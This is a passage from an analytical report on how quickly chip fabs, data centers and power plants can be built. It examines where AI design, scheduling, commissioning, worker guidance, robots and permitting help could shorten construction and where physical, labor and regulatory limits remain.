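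Western carmakers can narrow the gap by converting an existing plant. Denain and Rivière put the conversion of Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from gasoline to electric vehicles at 8 to 10 months. The plant already had its walls, roof and utilities, and a trained workforce nearby. Because the figure is a range for a single project, it looks more like a planned schedule than a measured time, which makes Louisville weaker evidence than Shanghai.

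Dylan Patel says Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, but he doesn't name them, give their size or say when the count starts. Amazon builds many similar buildings, so it can probably reuse drawings, suppliers and crews. Even so, its first seven buildings at New Carlisle took 16 months from land clearing.

| Project | What the count covers | Time | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
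| Colossus | First site work to 100,000 chips | 122–131 days | Empty factory, chips from Tesla, rented turbines |
| Colossus 2, first phase | Land clearing to 239 MW of IT power | Under 8 months | Existing building, rented turbines |
| Tesla Shanghai | Groundbreaking to trial production | 8 months | Existing car design, overlapping work, official support |
| Ford Louisville | Conversion to electric vehicles | 8–10 months | Existing plant |
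| Amazon's fastest data centers | Not specified | 8 months | Probably repeated designs |

Developers could make construction more repeatable by moving work into factories. Dwarkesh Patel compares today's data centers to cars that a mechanic assembles in the customer's driveway from parts shipped from around the world. Suppliers could instead deliver whole rows of servers with the power, cooling and cables already fitted. Dylan Patel expects this to reduce the number of electricians and plumbers needed on site. However, developers who adopt new designs early may face delays.

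### Could everyone build this fast?

These projects are well known because they were fast, so they are weak evidence of what a typical builder could achieve. Other developers have plenty of money and face a similar cost of delay to xAI. Yet companies such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months to build large clusters, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by Bisnow, while Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 MW. If money and urgency were enough, the gap should be smaller, so xAI must have had something else its rivals lacked, perhaps a suitable building, early access to turbines, better management or a greater willingness to risk lawsuits.

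AI could conceivably supply the better management, but it is harder to see how it could supply the buildings and turbines, and there weren't enough of those for everyone to copy xAI. According to SemiAnalysis, Solaris, one of xAI's suppliers, owned 600 MW of gas turbines, and about 400 MW were serving xAI. That left about 200 MW for a second developer with the same plan, and ten such developers would have had to wait for manufacturers to make more turbines.

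The supply of empty factories with good power connections is limited too. Dwarkesh Patel writes that for two decades data center developers reused power equipment from closed steel mills, car plants and other industrial sites. Now they are building much larger sites from scratch and competing with one another for equipment and skilled workers. Buyers can pay suppliers to expand, but the suppliers then need time to build their own factories.

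During the Second World War, the United States government put almost unlimited money and urgency behind synthetic rubber, an industry that barely existed. The country needed four years to build it, according to Denain and Rivière. Output grew more than fourfold a year, even though there was no large stock of idle rubber plants to convert.

None of the fast projects was a chip factory, where know-how is a further obstacle. Dylan Patel thinks Musk could probably build a *clean room*, the dust-free hall where chips are made, in a year or two, and would get faster with practice. He doubts that Musk could quickly develop the manufacturing process for it, because that depends on knowledge that TSMC, Intel and Samsung have built up over many years.

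## What AI can speed up in design, planning and commissioning

Designing a plant, planning the work and testing the result are mostly thinking and coordination, so AI could speed them up without robots. It could also save time that developers can't easily save by spending more. A developer can pay for a night shift, but experienced engineers are scarce, and each one who joins a design team is another person to keep informed.

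If AI finished the drawings instantly and every permit arrived the same day, Exyte's 38-month schedule for an American fab would still include 24 months of construction, so the project would go only about 1.6 times as fast. To shorten the project further, AI would have to prevent delays on the building site.

### Design and clashes

Engineers begin with what the plant must do, choose a layout, calculate the sizes of beams, pipes and cables, and then draw them. AI could draft several layouts to compare, do the calculations, and update all the other drawings when one changes.

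Faster design shortens a project only when other work is waiting for it. If the permit takes longer than the drawings, finishing the drawings early saves no time. American fab designers may still be drawing for about six months after construction starts, and speeding up that work saves no time either unless crews would otherwise run out of drawings.

A *clash* occurs when two parts would occupy the same space, for example when a cooling pipe is drawn running through a steel beam. Different firms often design the structure, the pipes and the wiring, so each set of drawings can be correct on its own and still conflict with the others. Engineers combine the drawings into a 3D model, and software flags the overlaps. AI could separate the serious clashes from the harmless ones, propose a new route for a pipe, and check that it doesn't cause another clash.

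If a design runs a pipe through space that something else occupies, an engineer can move the pipe on a screen in perhaps an hour. If nobody notices the clash until the pipe arrives, the crew has to stop while an engineer redraws the pipe and a workshop makes a new piece. The extra labor is minor. If 1% of a big fab's 100,000 connections were wrong and each took 20 hours to fix, the repairs would take 20,000 hours, less than 0.1% of the labor that goes into building the fab. The waiting is a bigger problem, because other crews may need the same space.

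Preventing errors can save more time than drawing faster. Suppose a design takes ten months, and construction starts after the first five. An AI that draws twice as fast brings the start forward by two and a half months. If six clashes on the critical path would each delay the project by three weeks, catching them during design saves about four months. A tool that drew twice as fast but caused two extra clashes of this kind would lose more than half of the time it saved.

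Good figures on how much time builders lose to such errors are hard to find. In Computer Weekly's *From chaos to clarity*, an executive at the software company ai71 says that poor links between the computer systems of developers, contractors and regulators can lead to "20% rework". His company sells a product meant to fix this, and it isn't clear whether the 20% refers to time, labor or cost.

Crews also lose time looking for answers in documents. The American contractor Suffolk is giving more than 1,500 field staff an AI tool from the startup Trunk Tools that searches drawings, contracts and past questions to the designers. *Suffolk Inks Enterprise Agreement with Trunk Tools, Cementing AI Partnership* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), a press release, cites a senior project manager's guess that the tool "probably saves days or weeks" for one person and months of labor for a team of twenty. The saved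 staff time shortens the project only if a crew on the critical path was waiting for the answer.

### Scheduling

A construction schedule lists the tasks, how long each should take, and which ones must come first. When a delivery is late, the planner has to find other work for the idle crew that won't get in another crew's way. Changing the order of tasks, called *resequencing*, can also shorten the critical path directly, for example by running two jobs at the same time that the planner had scheduled one after the other. An AI system could compare thousands of possible sequences every night, which no human planner has time to do.

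Westinghouse, which designs nuclear reactors, has tested AI for construction planning with Google. Nuclear News' *Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?* (2025) describes a demonstration on a single room of its AP1000 reactor. The software read the 3D design and worked with a list of 345 tasks, such as welding and pipe fitting. Planners need months to break a whole reactor down into such tasks by hand. The software then simulated late deliveries and missing workers, and predicted that the room would take about 160 days. Ten rounds of reordering the tasks cut the estimated cost from $3.8 million to about $2.8 million.

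The companies gave no figure for the days saved. Both costs are the software's estimates, and nobody built the room to check them. A whole plant has hundreds of thousands of tasks, so even a large saving in one room might not open the plant sooner. Google's *How Westinghouse is reenergizing nuclear power with — and for — AI* mentions "significant time and cost savings" in early pilots but gives no numbers. A better test will come if Westinghouse meets its goal of having ten of these reactors under construction in the United States by 2030.

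The Nuclear Company, an American firm that wants to build many reactors to one design, is developing a similar system called NOS with the software company Palantir. According to Power Magazine, Palantir engineers will work alongside the construction staff to connect data on supplies, workers, engineering and safety. World Nuclear News' *Companies partner on AI platform to speed up nuclear deployments* reports that the companies promise "schedule certainty" through constantly updated guidance to crews. Both articles describe plans for software the companies had yet to develop, so there were no results to measure.

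Researchers have tested AI scheduling more carefully, though not on working building sites. In *CONSTRUCTA*, Zhang and Yang (2025) hid some of the entries in an expert-made schedule of 4,340 activities for building a fab, then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to fill them in. Yang works at Intel, and Zhang did the research as an intern there. Given only random rows of the schedule, the model got 8.4% of the start and finish dates right. This rose to 25.9% when the researchers added definitions and the tasks most closely connected to the one in question, and to 37.3% when they also used a smaller model trained on experts' preferences.

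Newer models would probably score higher, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI can speed up construction, because Zhang and Yang measured how often the system agreed with the human planners. A system that always agreed would save the planners time but wouldn't open the fab any sooner, and one that found a faster order of work would lose points.

Simulated projects avoid this problem because researchers can run the same project under different schedulers and compare the finishing dates. In *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026), a program lists the activities that could start next and the ways to carry out each one. A language model picks an activity and a way to do it, the simulation moves forward, and the process repeats until the project is complete. The results depend on how realistic the simulated delays are, and a real foreman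 may not follow the schedule.

Some tools try to predict delays. ITPro's *How tech is changing the construction industry* reports that nPlan has trained its models on what the company says are more than 750,000 past project schedules, to correct for planners' optimism. A realistic forecast gives a data center developer time to postpone chip deliveries, but it doesn't make crews work faster.

Optimistic plans also make it harder to judge claims about time saved. Construction Today writes that scheduling tools like those of ALICE Technologies can cut project durations by 17%, but doesn't give the baseline. A fair baseline would be how long similar projects took. If a vendor instead compares two simulated schedules, a single late delivery may erase the saving.

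### Procurement, inspection and virtual commissioning

AI could help with procurement by listing the equipment in a half-finished design, asking for quotes and comparing the offers. If a project is waiting for a transformer, and AI cuts the time needed to specify and choose it from three months to two weeks, the transformer arrives two and a half months sooner. The manufacturer still takes 24 months to deliver it, though, and a buyer who orders before the design is settled may get the wrong one.

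Inspection is on the critical path when the next job would cover up the work being inspected. For example, crews can't pour concrete until someone has checked the steel bars it will cover. The check may take an hour, but the crew might wait days for the inspector. AI could compare site photographs with the design and warn the crew about mistakes before the inspector comes. ai71 claims that its monitoring of more than 100,000 homes and 150 towers cut idle construction time by 20%. Even if that is right, a site that stood idle for a tenth of its schedule would finish only 2% sooner.

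Commissioning is nearly always on the critical path because it comes last. In *virtual commissioning*, engineers do some of the testing beforehand on a *digital twin*, a computer model of how the plant looks and behaves. They might switch off a simulated chiller, check whether the control software starts the spare quickly enough, and correct the software if it doesn't.

Engineers still have to test the real plant, since a model based on the drawings won't show a leaking weld or a valve fitted backwards. Some commissioning is also physical work. Dylan Patel says ASML takes each EUV tool apart after building it, flies it to the customer in pieces, and needs many months to reassemble and retest it.

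Herbert Blaschitz, Exyte's technology chief, recommends virtual commissioning as the best way for Western fab builders to catch up with Taiwan. According to Semiconductor Digest, he argues that a digital twin lets engineers find obstacles before construction. The version Exyte sells does less than a full test of the plant. It predicts energy use, water use and carbon emissions during design and lets planners compare schedules, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. In its one example, a very large fab in Germany, Exyte reports energy savings and operating costs lower by millions of dollars a year, but doesn't claim that the fab opened sooner.

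Nvidia promotes a similar method for data centers. Mills's *NVIDIA Launches Omniverse DSX Blueprint* explains that engineers place digital models of real power and cooling equipment in a model of the building, then simulate heat and electricity to find failures before construction. Companies such as Bechtel and Vertiv then deliver sections assembled and tested in a factory. Mills writes that this "significantly reduces build time" but gives no figure, and credits the factory-made sections, which a developer could order without using AI.

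The launch post also says the design is validated at a new research center in Virginia, but Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, describes the center as a place where Nvidia and its partners will be able to test the ideas. Nvidia labels its public dataset for the design as a demonstration that is not for production use.

At New Carlisle, Buildings 11 and 16 took one to two months longer than usual to go from a finished roof to operation. Virtual commissioning might have prevented that delay if faulty controls caused it, but a digital twin would have made no difference if the cooling equipment arrived late.

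### Total savings

Suffolk and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate in a joint study that six uses of AI together can shorten construction schedules by 22–25% and cut costs by 17–20% (Thibault, 2026, *Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction*). The six uses are design, scheduling, procurement, permitting, factory-made components, and skilled labor and subcontracting (Quirke, 2026, *The six construction domains ripest for AI improvement*).

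The figures are a calculation of what AI could do, and Suffolk has an interest in the result because it markets itself as a leader in construction technology. As a rough guide, a cut of this size would reduce the time to build an American fab from 38 months to about 29, still ten months longer than Exyte's figure for Taiwan.

Academic reviews don't settle the matter either. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *6 AI-integrated systems and their benefits to the construction industry* (2026) summarizes a review that links AI to shorter schedules and fewer errors. The review ranks benefits and obstacles reported in earlier work, and its six "AI-integrated" technologies include drones and blockchain, so it gives little evidence of what a modern AI planner would add. No independent study seems to have compared finishing dates on real projects with and without AI scheduling yet.

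Data centers would be a good place to test AI planning. The founder of Surfaice, which sells AI to retail builders, told ITPro that about 80% of the building process is the same from one McDonald's to the next, compared with perhaps 20% for two skyscrapers. A data center campus with dozens of nearly identical buildings is more like the restaurants. Its developer could plan every other building with AI and compare the results. Alternating would matter because crews get faster with practice, so later buildings might go up sooner whether or not AI planned them.

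### The yield ramp

The yield ramp of a new fab is a hard test of Amodei's idea that AI could make some slow experiments unnecessary, because engineers can't fully check a process change until they have run wafers through it.

Dylan Patel says a wafer of advanced chips goes through thousands of steps, including about 70 rounds of printing, and that each layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter). A mistake in an early layer may show up only when engineers test the finished chip. They then look for the cause, adjust a machine or a recipe, and send more wafers through.

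If the ramp takes R rounds, each with W weeks of processing and A weeks of analysis, it lasts R × (W + A) weeks. Suppose a wafer has 70 layers and spends one day on each, so W is 10 weeks. If the engineers need two weeks for each analysis and four rounds in total, the ramp takes 48 weeks. An AI that did the analysis instantly would cut it to 40 weeks. An AI that was no faster than the engineers, but learned enough from each round to need only two rounds, would cut it to 24 weeks.

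AI could therefore help most by learning more from each wafer. It could vary the settings across wafers in a batch to answer many questions in one round. It could also search the measurements from thousands of steps for patterns that people miss, and find a fault weeks before the wafer is finished. Engineers already do some of this. They also start new wafers before the old ones are finished, so real rounds overlap more than they do in the formula.

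Simulation could remove some rounds. If a model accurately predicts how a change in temperature affects a layer, engineers can try a thousand temperatures on a computer and only the best few on wafers. This works where they understand the physics and have measured the machines well. A simulation won't predict a fault caused by a contaminated pipe or a vibration that nobody has measured. The chipmaker still has to run at least one batch from start to finish to confirm that the chips work, which would take 10 weeks in this example.

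How much AI could shorten the ramp thus depends on how many faults leave traces in data that the fab already collects. It also depends on access to records from earlier fabs. TSMC could train an AI on the records of its older fabs and use it to start up a new one, while a newcomer with an equally capable AI would first have to make many of the same mistakes.

Making a working process reliable can take years. Patel says that ASML had EUV technology working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. He doesn't say how much of that time was spent diagnosing problems, which AI might have shortened, and how much was spent building and testing new parts.

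If installation and the ramp take 6 to 12 months, as in Epoch AI's figures for existing fabs, removing both would shorten a new fab's lead time of four to five years by only 10–25%. AI could increase chip output sooner in fabs that are already running. If it raised a fab's yield from 70% to 77%, the fab would produce 10% more working chips from the same number of wafers.

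## AI-directed workers and robots on the building site

Even with perfect drawings and schedules, crews still have to dig foundations, lay pipes and connect cables. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, think labor might become the most acute shortage in the AI buildout, because nobody can yet manufacture workers. When they wrote, the 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene had over 5,000 workers. At the same ratio, 100 GW of data centers would need 417,000 people, though they call this a naive calculation. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers of all kinds.

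### How many workers the buildout needs

A site's headcount rises and falls, so hours worked are a better basis for such estimates. Oracle's Souders (2026) reports in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* that workers had put in nearly 20 million hours at the Abilene site by June 2026, with up to 9,000 workers on site. That is about 17 million hours per gigawatt, and the final total will be higher because crews hadn't finished the last buildings. Sam Altman has said he wants to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that pace would require about 430,000 full-time workers, close to the naive figure.

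This is only about 5% of American construction workers, but data centers need an unusually large number of electricians. If a third of the hours were electrical work (an invented share), building a gigawatt a week would occupy about 145,000 electricians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 821,000 electrician jobs in 2025 and expects only 75,900 more by 2035.

Patel and Dean expect that big salary offers and workers moving from other projects will ease the shortage for at least a few years. Developers can afford the salaries. The median American electrician earns $30.38 an hour, so 17 million hours at that rate cost about $0.5 billion before overtime and benefits. Doubling everyone's pay would add another $0.5 billion, which is less than the roughly $0.9 billion in value that a gigawatt's chips lose in one idle month.

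Construction workers do relocate quickly. More than 600 joined Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, in July 2026 alone, bringing its workforce above 2,700 (Pitcock, 2026, *Project Jupiter*). Only about 700 of the total workforce lived in the state.

However, few construction workers are out of work. Their unemployment rate fell to a record low of 3.1% in August 2026, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 22,000 Jobs In August, Construction Unemployment Rate Hits Record Low* (2026). In the association's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis*, 42% of firms said that a shortage of workers had delayed their projects, while 29% blamed electrical equipment. Electricians were the hardest craft workers to find, and 81% of firms with openings for them reported difficulty filling them. The association lobbies for more training money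 and for legal routes to hire foreign workers, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. The percentages also don't measure how long the delays lasted.

Higher pay at data centers can slow other projects that AI depends on. Fortune (2026) reports that data center work often pays builders more and worsens worker shortages on apartment, factory and healthcare projects. Those factories include fabs. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, written in the early years of America's chip subsidies, warned that fab builders would have to compete for skilled electricians and that few American builders had the experience to do the work. If a data center hires electricians away from a fab, it may open sooner but then wait longer for chips.

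Working the same people harder has limits too. A union electrician told Chow (2026, *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*) that 60-hour weeks are now common on data center jobs. At Abilene, glass panels weighing 1,400 pounds broke a worker's leg, and the subcontractor told federal safety officials that its employees had been rushing. Oracle says the site's injury rate is about 2.5 times lower than the industry norm, but declined to give Chow the data.

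### People working under AI direction

*AI-directed human labor* means people doing physical work under detailed, continuous instruction from AI systems. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe it as the stage before robots take over the work. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI system would watch the work, advise each person in real time, and change everyone's instructions when something went wrong. It would also use the recordings to find better methods for whole factories and industries.

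An assistant electrician might point a camera at a half-wired cabinet and have an AI tell them which cable to connect next. The AI could notice a loose connection before anyone switched on the power, and tell the next crew to start elsewhere until the assistant electrician had fixed it. None of this needs new machines. Davidson and Hadshar think that it could spread quickly in principle, but that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace.

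They estimate that this stage could raise total physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | US laborers earn $13–26 an hour; the best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | About 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2× | A guess at how many office workers would switch to manual work |
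| Total | About 10× | The product is 12, rounded down |

Davidson and Hadshar suggest the true gain could be larger, because AI might make people more productive than today's best workers. They call the note rough and say they are uncertain about these numbers. The estimate comes from comparing existing workers and firms, so it assumes AI direction could close most of the gaps between them.

Wages are weak evidence of those gaps, because one laborer may earn twice as much as another for doing a dangerous job, working in an expensive city or belonging to a strong union. Differences in output within a firm are better evidence, but they partly reflect strength, stamina and manual skill gained through practice, which instructions through an earpiece can't supply.

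AI direction might do more for beginners. Half of the firms in the contractors' survey said applicants lacked the necessary skills, certificates or licenses. American electricians usually learn through an apprenticeship. If AI could guide a new apprentice safely through half of an experienced electrician's tasks, more people could do electrical work, even if experienced electricians got no faster.

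The threefold gain from better-run firms probably comes partly from things that AI can't provide by giving advice. A top firm may own newer machines, and it may employ better workers, whose advantage is already included in the estimate. Suppose machines account for a factor of 1.5 in the top firms' lead and better workers for 1.25. That leaves 3/(1.5 × 1.25), or 1.6, for management, and the total gain falls from twelvefold to about sixfold.

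Exyte's construction schedules provide a rough check. In them, Taiwanese crews build about 1.8 times as fast as American ones, partly because the Taiwanese work around the clock. McKinsey reports a smaller gain on a fab project, which it says finished eight weeks sooner after managers set up a central hub to track progress and risks. That would be a saving of about 8% on a 24-month schedule. McKinsey advises companies on such projects, and it doesn't say how it estimated how long the project would have taken without the hub.

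Doubling the number of manual workers is hardest to imagine in construction, where it would take another 8 million Americans. In the contractors' survey, 83% of firms had lost some new field workers within 90 days. The most common explanation was that the job wasn't what the workers had expected, followed by its physical demands. Former office workers might leave for the same reasons, although some would stay because of higher pay and a lack of office jobs.

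Even a real tenfold gain in output per worker wouldn't make a project ten times faster. Suppose the pace of the crews determines 12 months of Exyte's 38-month schedule for an American fab, and the rest is spent on design, permits and waiting. Doubling the crews' output would save 6 months, and increasing it tenfold would save just under 11.

The effect on throughput could be much larger. If each worker produced ten times as much, the naive estimate of the workforce needed for 100 GW would fall from 417,000 people to about 42,000. Labor would then no longer be the main limit on how many data centers could be built at the same time.

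### Robots on building sites

Contractors have begun to use robots outdoors, mostly for moving earth and building solar farms. Bedrock Robotics fits excavators with sensors and computers, and some now run with nobody in the cab, Oitzman (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*. Built Robotics turns excavators into machines that drive steel piles, according to ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects*.

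Maximo, a company that grew out of the American utility AES, makes a robot that installs solar panels (PV Tech, *You're going to see a lot more of these*, 2026). Terabase Energy's Terafab is a small outdoor factory that joins panels to steel tubes and sends the assemblies across the site on driverless vehicles, according to pv magazine (2026).

| Machine | Task and site | Reported rate | What people still do |
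|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock excavator | Clearing, digging and filling, including at a water treatment plant in Nevada and a large site in Texas | Not given | Set the plan and help when a machine gets stuck |
| Built Robotics pile driver | Driving piles on four solar projects with the contractor Blattner | 2.5 times the usual weekly output on some projects | Refuel the machines and bring more piles |
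| Maximo 3.0 | Installing 100 MW of panels at Bellefield, California, with four robots | More than one panel a minute; up to 24 an hour per person | Drive the machine and check each row |
| Terafab V2 | Assembling and carrying panels; field tests complete | 20 MW a week per line in ideal conditions | Unload each assembly and mount it by hand |

All of these rates come from the companies or their executives. They also measure different things, since a robot can save labor, time or both.

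The pile driver seems to get more done mainly because it works longer hours. A machine that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, 2.8 times as long as a crew on a 60-hour week. If it gets 2.5 times as much done, it is slightly slower per hour than the crew. The company's chief executive suggests running the robots overnight only when piling falls behind and would hold up the next crew. A contractor could get some of the same benefit from a human night shift, but workers are scarce at remote solar sites.

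Bedrock's machines do work that is often on the critical path, because crews can't pour a foundation until the ground is ready. But replacing the operator doesn't necessarily make the digging faster, because even an excavator that can run without breaks has to stop when there is no truck to load. In an earlier project, Bedrock's excavators loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock into trucks with human drivers, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*.

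Bedrock's technology chief told Oitzman that speeding up projects will require excavators, bulldozers and trucks that work together, which the company is still developing. For now, Bedrock's main benefit may be easier staffing, since it usually takes at least five years to master an excavator. Bedrock also cites a forecast that over 40% of construction workers will retire within five years. That seems too high, because by its own figures only 20% are over 55.

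Maximo offers the clearest saving in labor. Its crews install nearly twice as many solar panels per person as is usual in the region and, according to Maximo, reach full speed within weeks instead of two to three months. AES claims to cut panel installation time by up to 50% on selected parts of projects, but says elsewhere that preparing the site takes almost the same work as before.

Terabase's ideal rate is far beyond its experience so far. Its chief executive wants to build a gigawatt in ten weeks. That would take five lines, each installing 20 MW a week and running day and night without a break. By April 2026, Terabase had installed a total of only 40 MW with the first version of the system, as much as one new line should install in two weeks at the ideal rate. The company plans to automate the mounting of the assemblies in 2027.

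If robots made large solar farms quick to build, data center developers would have another way to get power. Patel and Dean estimate that a 1 GW data center running only on solar power would need batteries and 4–7 GW of panels to make up for nights and cloudy weather. They doubt that a developer could hire the 30,000 people needed to install them across 20,000 acres.

Judging by Maximo's figures, mounting panels is probably a small part of that work. Its Bellefield job involved about 180,000 panels for 100 MW, so 4 GW would need around 7.2 million. At 12 panels an hour, roughly the usual rate by hand, mounting them would take 600,000 hours, or a year's work for 300 people. Unless the estimate of 30,000 is far too high, most of the labor must go into other jobs, such as installing piles, cables and batteries. In that case, mounting panels twice as fast would barely reduce the workforce.

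Robots can help with some of those other jobs. The contractor Mortenson says its semi-automated pile drivers need about half the usual workforce, according to PV Tech's *Mortenson deploys robotic pile distribution system to speed up solar project construction*. But a simpler design might save more labor than any of these machines. Patel and Dean cite an estimate that using panels fixed to the ground, rather than ones that follow the sun, could reduce the land and labor needed to about 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. The developer would need more panels to produce the same electricity, though panels are cheap.

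### Wiring, pipes and clean rooms

Earthworks and solar farms suit robots because the work is outdoors in open space and consists of a few operations repeated thousands of times. Much of the work in a data center or fab is indoors, where an electrician may have to pull a cable through a crowded ceiling, find a pipe in the way, and connect the cable to a cabinet that another crew installed slightly out of place. In a fab, a mistake in one of the roughly 100,000 machine connections can contaminate a clean room or damage an expensive tool. None of the four robots in the table does this kind of work, so their results are a poor guide to how soon other robots could.

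If preparing the ground for a data center took three months (an invented figure), robots that halved that time would save six weeks. Halving the usual 150 days between finishing the roof and starting operation would save two and a half months, but much of that time is spent on electrical work, cooling and testing, where robots would have to handle more varied tasks or wait for people to finish theirs.

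Moving indoor work to a factory would also make it easier to automate. McKinsey describes prefabricated clean rooms and utility equipment that arrives already mounted on frames. A robot in a workshop can weld the same pipe section many times with good lighting and everything in its expected place. Crews still have to join the sections on site, and McKinsey warns that prefabrication means harder logistics, more quality checks and a slow return on investment. Prefabrication works best when engineers plan for it from the start, so it helps less on a project whose drawings are nearly finished.

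Shipping can cancel out the advantage of assembling equipment in a factory. Terabase's chief executive told pv magazine that earlier attempts to assemble solar equipment in distant factories were not worthwhile because the pieces were too big and heavy to transport well. Terabase therefore moved its factory to the site, where it had to protect the robots from hail, dust, ants and badgers. Racks of servers are worth far more per truckload than solar panels, so shipping is less of a concern for data center developers.

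### Whether cognitive AI would soon bring capable robots

How long people keep doing this work depends partly on how soon AI can control robots well enough to do it. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this ability will arrive with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and accepts that current systems are not close to it.

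He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because it would already have the skills needed. Mechanical engineering and animation, for example, require spatial reasoning and an ability to predict how objects move. Some remote work also requires reacting in real time and learning on the job.

Binder doesn't think the machines are the obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to build underwater and perform surgery. Even a crude hand can do a lot under good control. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook.

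Forethought expects AI to automate physical tasks later than cognitive ones. Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons. Physical tasks vary more than cognitive ones, especially AI research. They involve real-world complications that don't arise in software. There is also much less data on how people do them. Companies have vast stores of documents and meeting notes, but recording how a plumber's hands move is expensive.

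The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they count time from different levels of AI capability. Binder starts from an AGI that can do every remote job. If that includes operating a robot from a distance, his conclusion almost follows from his definition. Davidson and Hadshar allow for AI that automates most research and office work but is still bad at manual work. Both positions could be right if that AI arrives several years before Binder's AGI.

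They do disagree about whether skill at desk work carries over to handling objects. The history of remote control supports Binder on hardware, but the operators were people with a lifetime of practice at handling things. An AI that can design a pipe fitting might not notice from a slight change in resistance that it is screwing the fitting on crookedly. Binder also says remote control was worth using only where a person couldn't be present, so the old machines were probably slower or more expensive than workers on site.

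Experience on building sites so far fits Forethought's point about data. Bedrock trained its system on tens of thousands of hours in the field and then tested it for a year under human supervision, all for one family of tasks. Maximo's commercial chief told PV Tech that data from its 180,000 panel installations makes it much quicker to adapt the robot to a new type of panel, which might once have taken years, but this is a much smaller change than going from solar panels to plumbing.

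A good test of Binder's view would be to give each new generation of general AI models the same unfamiliar building task, such as connecting a cooling pipe, and measure how many hours of robot practice each generation needs. If the hours fell sharply as the models got better at office work, that would support the view. If each task still needed its own large collection of recordings, contractors would have to rely on people for longer, perhaps with AI directing them.

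Even if Binder is right, the first capable AI would have few robots to control, and Forethought expects that making millions of them will take years. During those years, AI could still direct existing construction workers.

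## Permits, grid connections and licenses

Companies have to wait for permission to build, whether they use human crews or robots. A data center developer may need a town to allow industrial use of the land, a state agency to approve emissions from backup generators, and a grid operator to agree to supply power.

The wait for approval has up to five parts. The applicant prepares documents, and officials analyze them and ask questions. The law adds some fixed periods, such as the 30 days the public usually gets to comment on a major air permit. Opponents may then sue, and a court can stop the work while it decides. A government may also refuse or suspend approvals for political reasons, however good the application is.

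AI could speed up much of the paperwork and analysis by drafting applications, checking them for gaps before officials do, and answering routine questions within hours. But some evidence takes time to collect. An applicant for a major air permit may have to measure the local air for up to a year, and a biologist may have to wait until spring to count nesting birds.

Only a legislature or an agency can shorten a fixed comment period. AI would help both sides in a lawsuit, and opponents with little money might gain the most, because it can search a thousand-page study for mistakes. If voters don't want a data center nearby, AI might help the developer find a quieter cooling system or a more remote site, but officials could still reject the project.

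Suppose getting permission takes 24 months, with 8 for preparing documents, 6 for official analysis, 3 for waiting periods of fixed length and 7 for a lawsuit. If AI sped up the preparation and analysis fivefold, the total would fall to about 13 months. If a governor then suspended approvals for six months, the total would rise to about 19.

### What each facility needs

| Facility | Main permissions in the United States | Who decides |
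|---|---|---|
| Fab | Zoning, air and water permits; a federal environmental review if the project depends on federal money, land or permits | Local governments, state agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Army Corps of Engineers |
| Gas power plant | Site approval, air permit, gas supply, grid connection | Local governments, state agencies, pipeline regulators, the grid operator |
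| Nuclear reactor | Construction permit, then a separate operating license; grid connection | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the grid operator |
| Data center | Zoning, stormwater permit, air permit for generators, grid connection | Local governments, state agencies, the utility and grid operator |

For a fab or a gas plant, the air permit often matters most because the developer needs it before starting construction. VerWey cites a 2017 White House report that found getting the permit can take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. The EPA later set a goal of six months.

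Several agencies can review a project at the same time. When Samsung wanted to expand its fab in Austin in 2014, the Army Corps of Engineers, the state and the city all reviewed the project concurrently. When reviews overlap, AI would shorten the wait only if it sped up the slowest one.

### Federal environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 makes federal agencies study the effects of a major action before they take it. For projects with the largest effects, the agency writes an *environmental impact statement*, which can be hundreds of pages long. VerWey cites a White House count of 1,276 statements filed between 2010 and 2018, which took 4.5 years on average. Some very slow reviews raised that average, and the median was about 3.5 years.

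The old average is a poor forecast for a project that starts now, because the rules have changed a lot since then. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, although agencies can extend both. In 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, told judges to defer more to agencies about what a review should cover. The same year, the White House withdrew its government-wide rules for these reviews, leaving agencies to rely on their own. Congress also let applicants pay for a faster review that year.

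A company that builds a fab on private land with its own money may not need a federal review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). VerWey worried in 2021 that federal subsidies would trigger these reviews for new fabs, but Congress exempted many subsidized fabs in 2024.

### Do permits explain Taiwan's lead?

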